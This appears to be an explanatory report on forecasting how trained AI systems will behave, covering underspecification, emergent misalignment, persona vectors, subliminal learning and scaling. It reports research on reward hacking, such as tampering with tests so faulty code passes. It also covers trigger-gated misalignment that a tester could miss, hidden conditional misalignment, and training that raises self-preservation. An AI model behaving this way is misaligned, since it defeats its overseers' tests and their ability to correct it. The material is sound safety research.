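# Predicting the behaviour of AI systems whose final design emerges during development

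## How a system's design comes about during development

Developers of modern AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, set up a process that automatically adjusts billions of numbers over weeks or months. Most other software does what its programmers wrote it to do, but the developers of an AI system intend only some of its behaviour and discover the rest by testing. Predicting how such a system will behave therefore means predicting the result of the process before the system exists. Anyone deciding whether to start a development project, continue it or release its product relies on such a prediction, even if only tacitly.

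Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with video games. A video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but nobody knows at a precise level why a language model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. Quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, Amodei says such systems are "grown more than they are built", and he compares developing them to setting the conditions in which a plant or a bacterial colony grows. The comparison is fair, but forecasters also need to know how much of a system's final design the conditions determine, which it leaves open.

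### What developers fix and what training determines

Before training starts, developers choose an architecture, which sets how many layers of arithmetic an input passes through and how the layers connect. The adjustable numbers in these layers, called parameters, start with random values. Developers also choose the data (for a language model, mostly text) and a training signal, which is a rule for scoring the model's outputs. Their budget for compute, the total amount of calculation, limits the model's size and the number of examples it can go through.

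A training run is one continuous process in which data or rewards adjust the parameters. The number that training drives down is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 on the right token contributes 0.69 to the average, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

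θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to them, and η for the step size. Practical training programs refine this rule. Developers write all of the rule, but it contains no instructions for translation, arithmetic or flattery. If the finished model can translate or tends to flatter, the parameters came to produce that behaviour because it lowered the loss or accompanied something that did.

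Large models usually pass through several stages of training. Pre-training runs the procedure above on a very large, general body of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test or return to. They often test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes one benchmark, SWE-bench, in which the model receives a real codebase and a bug report and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

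Development gives a system capabilities, which are what it can do when it tries and has a good prompt, and dispositions, which are what it tends to do when it has several options. For example, being able to write software for breaking into a bank is a capability, while whether the model does so when a stranger asks depends on its dispositions. Most benchmarks measure capability. Dispositions are harder to test because the test has to leave the choice open and the model may behave differently in situations the test doesn't cover.

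### Trained networks, self-editing agents and chains of models

In the simplest case, the design stops changing when training stops, as with Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 it could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Anthropic chose the data and the training signal for each model, and the task lengths measure the result.

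A network on its own turns inputs into outputs. To act, it needs surrounding software, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold. The paper describes an agent at time *t* as a pair (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the network's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Behaviour depends on both, so an agent can gain an ability without further training, for instance when it acquires a new tool. Changes to the parameters are slow, expensive and broad in their effects, while changes to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo. Notes that vanish when a task ends don't count as changes to either.

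A self-modifying system can change the code, parameters or instructions that determine its own later behaviour. An early example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. Its rules of thumb for solving problems were pieces of code that the program could generate, alter and test. But Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Predicting what EURISKO would become therefore also required predicting the user's judgement.

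In a chain of models, each model helps to build the next rather than changing itself. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In one experiment, agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring. These are a company's figures about its own product, and Anthropic says that no system yet designs its successor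 autonomously. Even partial delegation matters to a forecaster, because the present model makes some of the choices that shape the next one, so a wrong forecast about the present model carries over into the forecast for the next.

### From the child machine to seed AI

Alan Turing (1950) thought that programming a machine mind by hand would be too slow. He estimated that a machine able to hold a conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people working at his pace of a thousand digits of program a day would need fifty years to write that much. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead, and then educating it. Some of the education would use rewards and punishments, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning: whatever came just before a reward would become more likely, and whatever came just before a punishment less likely.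 He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, and compared an experimenter trying one design after another to natural selection.

Turing wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number given. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most a thousand bits, which is very little information for specifying a mind. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought that a very large number of solutions would do so. Together, these remarks explain why a training signal leaves much of a system's behaviour undetermined, since it rules out behaviours that score badly but does little to choose among the rest. Turing thought the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine but could still predict its behaviour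 to some extent, especially in the later education of a machine of well-tried design.

Ren and colleagues class the child machine as a learning system, not a self-improving one, because its rules for learning stay fixed while it learns. The British mathematician Irving John Good went further in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), arguing that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. His better-known statement, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice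 Machine, Superintelligent*, including its proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's argument for an explosion concerns the machine's capability and does not establish that it would have the disposition this proviso requires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put the idea in engineering terms. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, he said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both its code and its architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its added intelligence to do so again. In another message, Yudkowsky distinguished this from ordinary learning, in which an outside process improves the system but does not itself improve. He warned against assuming that growth driven from within would be at least exponential early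 on, or at most exponential later. This caution is useful to forecasters whether they expect fast or slow growth, because trends from one kind of system may not apply to the other.

### Three claims about unpredictability

The statement that nobody can predict what an AI system will become can mean that prediction is impossible in principle, that current methods are inadequate, or that nobody has tried. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

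The claim that a system's final design is impossible to predict, even in principle, is the hardest to defend in general. A training run is a calculation, and repeating it with the same code, data, starting values and order of arithmetic produces the same parameters. But the repeat takes as much computation as building the system, so it is no use as a forecast. Turing gave a small example of an outcome that is fixed but hard to foresee. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, though a person with the program could have worked out every reply.

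Computability theory shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever behave in a given way. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program. There are also narrower limits on what a system can certify about changes it makes to itself. Yampolskiy (2015) analysed the computational limits on self-improving software, but also introduced a theory intended to predict the general behaviour of such software.

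Claims about present methods can become outdated. Amodei's remark that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses its words is one such claim, and better instruments could make it false. Anthropic made another when it admitted that it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the judgement needed to choose research problems. The proper evidence for such a claim is a record of serious forecasts that failed.

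If developers find an ability they did not expect, they have shown only that nobody predicted it. This is much weaker evidence that the ability was unpredictable than a failed forecast would be. To learn more, somebody has to write down a forecast before the training run. A person can easily decline to predict one thing about future machines and still predict another well. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good guessed that the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is at least the direction the field has taken. In the next sentence, he asked who he was to guess what principles later machines would devise.

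### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*). Its programmers could not have listed its moves beforehand. Arbital's article *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who build a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot predict its exact moves unaided. A reader's comment on the article points out that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, so the principle describes a practical limit. As the program gets stronger, its makers can predict more confidently that it will win.

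The essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how an observer can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster can only guess the best move available, so the guesses for the two players are the same in any given position. The weak player still expects the game to end in a win for Kasparov. An enormous number of final positions would fit that prediction, but a draw or a loss would prove it wrong. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through a city the passenger does not know cannot foresee the turns, but can be sure of the destination if the passenger knows that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

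Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim, because they had written in the goal of winning, and they could judge its strength from earlier games. Developers can also measure a trained network's competence, at least roughly, but they choose a training signal instead of writing in the aim, and what the network tends to do comes out of training. Predicting a result from a goal is therefore least reliable when it is unclear what the system tends to do. A system that rewrites itself may also change its competence or its aims after someone has measured them.

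A better question, then, is which properties of the future system people can foresee, how far ahead and with what error. Many possible systems share a property such as "scores below 20% on this test" or "refuses this kind of request", so the forecaster does not need to know which of them will appear. The chess master David Levy made such a forecast in 1968, when he bet two AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978, though he could not know the design of programs that nobody had yet written. According to *Chess and Informatics*, he won the deciding match by 4.5 to 1.5 but lost one game, the first that a computer had taken from a master. His forecast specified an opponent, a result and a date, and did not cover what would happen afterwards.

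Developers begin forecasting a system's behaviour before training, when they state how it should behave and estimate what the data and the training signal will produce instead. They then use small training runs to fit scaling laws, which are formulas relating loss or performance to model size, data or compute. These help predict what a system trained in a large run will be able to do. During the large run, developers test checkpoints and choose where to stop. If the system can propose changes to itself, someone has to decide which ones to accept and then track the system through the resulting versions. Safety assessment has to start before the final version exists, because developers need it to decide whether to continue, pause or end the work, and that decision often cannot wait.

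## Stating the intended behaviour and foreseeing what training will produce

### What a written target fixes

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the update ranked instructions by priority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI also began measuring how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

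*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Several Claude models are listed as authors, so earlier systems helped to write the target for later ones. The 84-page document names Claude as its primary reader, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It replaced a 2023 version that consisted of instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The new text mostly gives principles and reasons, but it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses, according to Azar's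 *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

A written target helps a forecaster because it defines failure. Anyone can look up which instruction should take priority in a conflict and write a test for it. But the text has no direct effect on the model's parameters. Developers turn it into example conversations and rankings, training turns those into parameter changes, and the finished model is then used in situations that none of the examples covered. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in the preface to the constitution, quoted in the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026): "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals."

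Training for one value can also change others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. Developers could not foresee this effect just by reading the instruction to be empathetic.

### Underspecification

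*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general explanation for part of the gap. Developers usually judge a trained model by its error on held-out data, which are examples kept back for testing from the same source as the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out error. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, since (3, 7) and (9, 1) both solve it. If developers select only on held-out error, the model they get depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

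An underspecified procedure is a different problem from flawed data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Any model with the best possible score on such data will use the ink, so a careful person who looks through the images can foresee the defect. But two models from the same underspecified procedure may have different defects, and no one can tell from the data which model will have which defect.

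D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the expected behaviour as an explicit contract, then running stress tests with inputs designed to reveal breaches of it. They trained models with different random seeds in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In every field, models that did equally well on held-out data performed differently on stress tests.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already measured such differences. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pre-trained parameters and differed only in the random starting values of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On held-out data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1%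 of the answers.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences for which a word-matching shortcut gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Guessing would give 50% on these items. The 100 copies averaged 19%, with scores ranging from 0% to 66.2%. All the copies scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers.

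A forecaster who had trained a few of these copies could have predicted with some confidence that the next one would fail on passives, but could have offered only a wide range for the doctor and lawyer example. Repeated runs are therefore useful even when their results differ, because they show which behaviours the training procedure determines and which depend on the random seed. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would have varied more if the pre-training, which is the expensive part, had also been repeated with new seeds.

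### Dispositions across seeds in newer models

Researchers have since repeated the experiment on chat models with far fewer copies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores for five models for each pairing of a base model and a dataset, using SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned for four passes over the data scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. That gap is much narrower than BERT's, but five runs usually show a smaller range than a hundred, and the score averages over many kinds of request.

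*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines human-like cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three random seeds. Some biases were stable across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied slightly less, though *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) shows that seeds affect capabilities too. Bias scores averaged across the three seeds correlated strongly with those of the fully fine-tuned model, so a forecaster does better with the mean of several low-compute runs than with any single run.

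Larger models may be easier to forecast. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. The models' predictions first converged and then diverged. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. However, the comparison covers the prediction of ordinary text, and the BERT copies also agreed closely on ordinary examples.

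There is still little evidence on how the random seed affects the dispositions that matter most to safety. Many of the 2026 experiments below trained each model only once, so a difference between two of their results may partly reflect the seed.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes and found that the models then behaved badly across a broad range of subjects, many of them unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), when the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, it became misaligned only when the trigger was present. A tester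 who did not know the trigger could have passed the model as safe. Other groups have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

Few developers would fine-tune a product on deliberately harmful advice, so Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested training on false but harmless answers. They had a model write wrong answers to questions on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level, with correct answers as a control. They then asked the resulting models unrelated questions, including those from Betley's experiment. Among the models trained on wrong arithmetic answers, the share of misaligned answers rose from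 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The models kept nearly all of their general capability, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the misalignment.

The researchers also measured how much probability the original model gave to the answers it was about to learn. The less probability it gave them, the more misaligned the trained model became, with a correlation stronger than 0.8 in each of the four subjects. The researchers found this pattern across finished runs, but a developer can take the measurement before training, so it is worth trying as a forecast on new runs.

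The strength of the effect varies a great deal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models on thirteen datasets, with one seed for each combination, and finds no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility. Deception rose most consistently, and every model's answers became less coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces some earlier findings to superficial features of the data. A few well-behaved examples had seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but after the researchers evened out one such feature without changing the examples' meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

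Controls matter here as well. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The model's rate of unsafe responses to attack-style prompts rose from 40.75% before fine-tuning to 45.40% with the insecure code and 47.85% with the secure code. The security holes therefore cannot explain the rise in that model on that measure. Almost any fine-tuning may weaken safety training somewhat, and without a harmless control, researchers would count that loss as emergent misalignment.

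Underspecification suggests that many solutions fit the narrow data, some with broad misbehaviour and some without, but training may still strongly favour some of them. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction, and argued that the optimiser reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions without the broad misbehaviour by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. If that holds more widely, emergent misalignment is more regular than the chance variation among the BERT copies, and so a better candidate for forecasting.

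Nobody appears to have forecast it, however, and Hunter and colleagues list it among several results that surprised researchers. A surprising result may still have been predictable, so the later experiments that scored forecasts are more informative.

### Reward hacking and the wording of the prompt

The experiments so far used fine-tuning on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of change with no bad examples in the data, because the model finds the bad behaviour itself. One such behaviour is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by tampering with a test so that faulty code passes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind the company uses on its real models, also led to emergent misalignment.

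A separate experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tracked when misalignment increased during training. It rose clearly when a model began to hack its reward, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Because these runs share a training set-up, the comparison suggests that the hacking itself caused the rise. A developer who can detect when hacking starts therefore has a warning sign during training.

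The wording of the training prompt changed what the models generalised from training. In inoculation prompting, developers rewrite the prompt so that it asks for the undesirable behaviour or presents it as acceptable for the task. The model still hacks and earns the reward. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, models trained with such prompts ended up about as well aligned as models that had never hacked. According to Hunter and colleagues, the inventors of the technique think it makes the behaviour less surprising in context, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

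The same researchers also tried to get this protection by training a model on synthetic documents which taught that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief much more often, even in debates and under hostile prompting, but it still became misaligned from reward hacking. Its stated beliefs about reward hacking were therefore a poor guide to how training on that behaviour would generalise. The prompt around each attempt did have a large effect, so a forecaster who knows the reward rule and the tasks but not the prompts is missing important information.

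Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may not be real. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarise it, inoculation prompting, diluting the bad data and further fine-tuning on harmless data all made models look aligned on general tests, but the models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training context. Anyone predicting the effect of inoculation should test on such prompts too.

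### Persona vectors

To forecast how training will change a model's disposition, a developer needs something to measure beforehand in the data or the untrained model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one such measurement, the persona vector, which uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The developer first picks a trait, such as dishonesty, and collects two sets of responses to the same questions, one set showing the trait and one showing its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

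*v* = mean(*h* | trait) − mean(*h* | opposite)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can run automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Each layer gives a different vector, so Liu and colleagues, following the original method, add each one to the model's activations during conversation and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

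To examine a training dataset, the developer runs its examples through the untrained model and computes how far their activations lie along *v*:

*s*(*D*) = average of (*h* · *v*) / |*v*| over the examples in *D*

The figure means little alone, so the developer subtracts the same figure for a reference dataset. A high result suggests that training on *D* will push the model towards the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues also reported a strong correlation between how far a model moved along the vector during fine-tuning and how strongly it later showed the trait. That movement can only be measured after fine-tuning, so of the two measures, only the projection of the data can serve as a forecast.

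Liu and colleagues put persona vectors and related methods through a large test. They trained four base models, by two methods, on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and recorded the effect on 66 values. If *a* is the share of test dilemmas in which the model sided with a value before training and *a′* the share afterwards, they scored an increase as

*G* = (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

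A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 100%. The researchers then asked whether two values with similar vectors in the untrained model also affected each other during training.

The researchers scored forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 when a forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, while comparing the written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. This is an uncomfortable result for someone drafting a behaviour specification, because two values that sound alike on paper may have almost nothing to do with each other in training. Even a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the ordering unexplained, although the researchers estimate that no method of this type could exceed about 0.89.

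*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that these vectors form early in pre-training and still steer the model after all later training stages. A developer could therefore extract them from an early checkpoint. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all their models (average correlation 0.84), so a small model might be enough for an initial check.

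Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a case in which the method fails. They chose 12 recent facts and taught the model a false version of each in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the falsehood was true. The first produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both datasets scored higher than their true counterparts on the vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other, so the scores did not predict which would cause more misalignment.

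Ordinary screening did worse on the same data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and a language model asked to judge harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both tools caught between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A filter that catches most openly harmful advice can therefore miss other data that misaligns the model.

### Forecasts from other models and from reading the data

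A developer can also train a different model first. Hunter and colleagues tested this against several cheaper methods. They picked 24 traits, among them power-seeking, cooperation and spitefulness, and pushed models towards each in turn. They then measured the change in all the others, which they call spillover. For ordinary fine-tuning on examples, these were the rank correlations between forecast and result:

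| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked to predict | about 0.35 at best |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The effect measured in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

Claude made its forecasts without access to the results, so this is a fair test of advance prediction. Asking the models themselves gave the right direction of change in a modest 60% of cases. Training another model works much better but takes correspondingly more resources. Using a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, requires no training and comes fairly close to that accuracy, so it is a sensible first check.

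These figures depend on the training method. Spillover from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from fine-tuning on examples, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should run the small experiment with reinforcement learning too. Because the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model once, part of the remaining error may be seed noise that no forecaster could have predicted.

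Some of the spillovers came from training for traits that a specification might reasonably ask for. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests, training for duty-based ethics raised self-preservation, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness. The effect of cooperation training was the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology, which should make developers wary of reasoning about models as if they were people.

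Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The researchers fitted their own forecaster on the 12 weaker models and scored it on the 5 strongest, using datasets it had not seen, much as a developer would have to use it on a new model.

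Their forecaster combines four numbers in a simple statistical formula. Two are how often the failure has appeared in past runs and how often the untrained model shows it. The other two are scores from a language model, which reads the dataset and rates how consistently the data push towards that particular failure and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. The formula gives most of the weight to the last score.

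The main measure is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and this forecaster scored 0.801. The best of the 17 leading language models, asked directly, scored 0.653, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same four numbers as the forecaster, it ranked the cases almost as well, scoring 0.785, though its probabilities were much less accurate.

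The accuracy of the probabilities is a harder test. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 0. The forecaster scored 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so answering "22%" to every question would have scored about 0.17. The forecaster's score is roughly a fifth lower, which is a real improvement, but it is still far from reliable enough to clear a dataset for use.

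There are also reasons to doubt how widely the result applies. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions and used small datasets of 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the models usually improved on multiple-choice questions, but in a test with open-ended conversations the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

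### Subliminal learning as a hard case

A model can acquire a trait from training data in which a forecaster would find no sign of it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, say, and then have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same original model, the "student", on about 10,000 of the sequences. When asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", the student names cats more often than it did before, though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

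The strength of the effect varies greatly with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved owls named the owl in 9% of answers, while students of teachers that loved crimson named crimson in 65%. When the teachers hated owls or crimson, the rates were 0% and 3%. Yet the students' internal representations of images moved towards the trait whether the teacher loved or hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often rise too, so a developer who tested only for the teacher's favourite could miss some of what the student had picked up.

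Part of the signal is very simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then replaced every number with a random draw from that distribution. In small models, the resulting sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. Anyone can count how often the numbers occur, but a person could not detect a preference for dogs from the counts.

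The untrained model might be able to, since its activations respond to such patterns. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method closely related to persona vectors. They ran the dataset through the untrained model, averaged the activations at the last token of each example, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its preferences:

*ã* = *a* + *α* · mean(*h*)

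The multiplier *α* sets the strength. Any change in the answers is the forecast. A persona vector starts from a trait that somebody has chosen, whereas this average comes from the data alone. On Qwen3-14B, with data that carried four hidden preferences, the model named the preferred item at these rates:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
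| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a language model reading the data found nothing in any of the four datasets, so the first two rows are impressive. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but captures very little of the size of the change. The New York forecast has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on a control dataset without the hidden preference also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the steep drop seems to come from fine-tuning on such data in general, an effect the method does not capture.

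These numbers also somewhat overstate how well the method predicts. The researchers tried a range of values for *α* and took the best result as their prediction, but a developer who does not yet know the outcome may have no way to pick the right value. The average comes from the data alone, but somebody still has to choose which questions to ask. A developer who never thought to ask about Ronald Reagan would have received no warning about him. The check took about 450 seconds of computing for the panda data, compared with 2,519 seconds for the actual fine-tuning.

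### Explanations that came after the result

Much of the literature on emergent misalignment explains results that had already been observed. According to the most popular account, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on insecure code or bad advice then shifts the model towards a darker character, which behaves badly on every subject. Researchers have supported this account by finding an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Misalignment increases when they strengthen this feature and decreases when they weaken it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

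The account makes sense of the findings but did not predict them, and some of the evidence for it requires the finished model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that examples which moved a model further along the "evil" persona vector led to more evil behaviour, but it measures that movement by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. The strongest correlation in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' work has the same drawback. Misalignment correlated closely with how strongly the model still represented the true fact after learning the false one (0.96 on Betley's questions), but this can be measured only after training.

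The persona account can still be used to predict the effects of interventions, but its record there is mixed. If movement along a persona vector causes misalignment, blocking that movement should prevent it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a model with 32 billion parameters. But when researchers steered a smaller model away from the persona direction throughout training, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while steering it in a random direction lowered the rate. That experiment used one seed per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A developer who planned to use persona vectors as a safeguard would still have to test them on the specific model and training method first.

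## Forecasting capabilities from smaller training runs

Developers can forecast some capabilities more accurately than dispositions, because the loss in language-model training follows a regular curve as size increases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have traced this curve across sizes spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore spend a small part of the budget on small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it. Estimating what the large model will be able to do takes further steps, which introduce most of the error.

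### Predicting the loss

The developer chooses the architecture and data for the large run, then trains a series of smaller models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data and fits a formula to their final losses. Before relying on the formula, a careful developer predicts the loss of the largest small run from the others and notes the error. The developer then extrapolates to the large run, writes down the forecast with an error range, and compares it with the result.

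The standard formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained over 400 models and then a larger one called Chinchilla:

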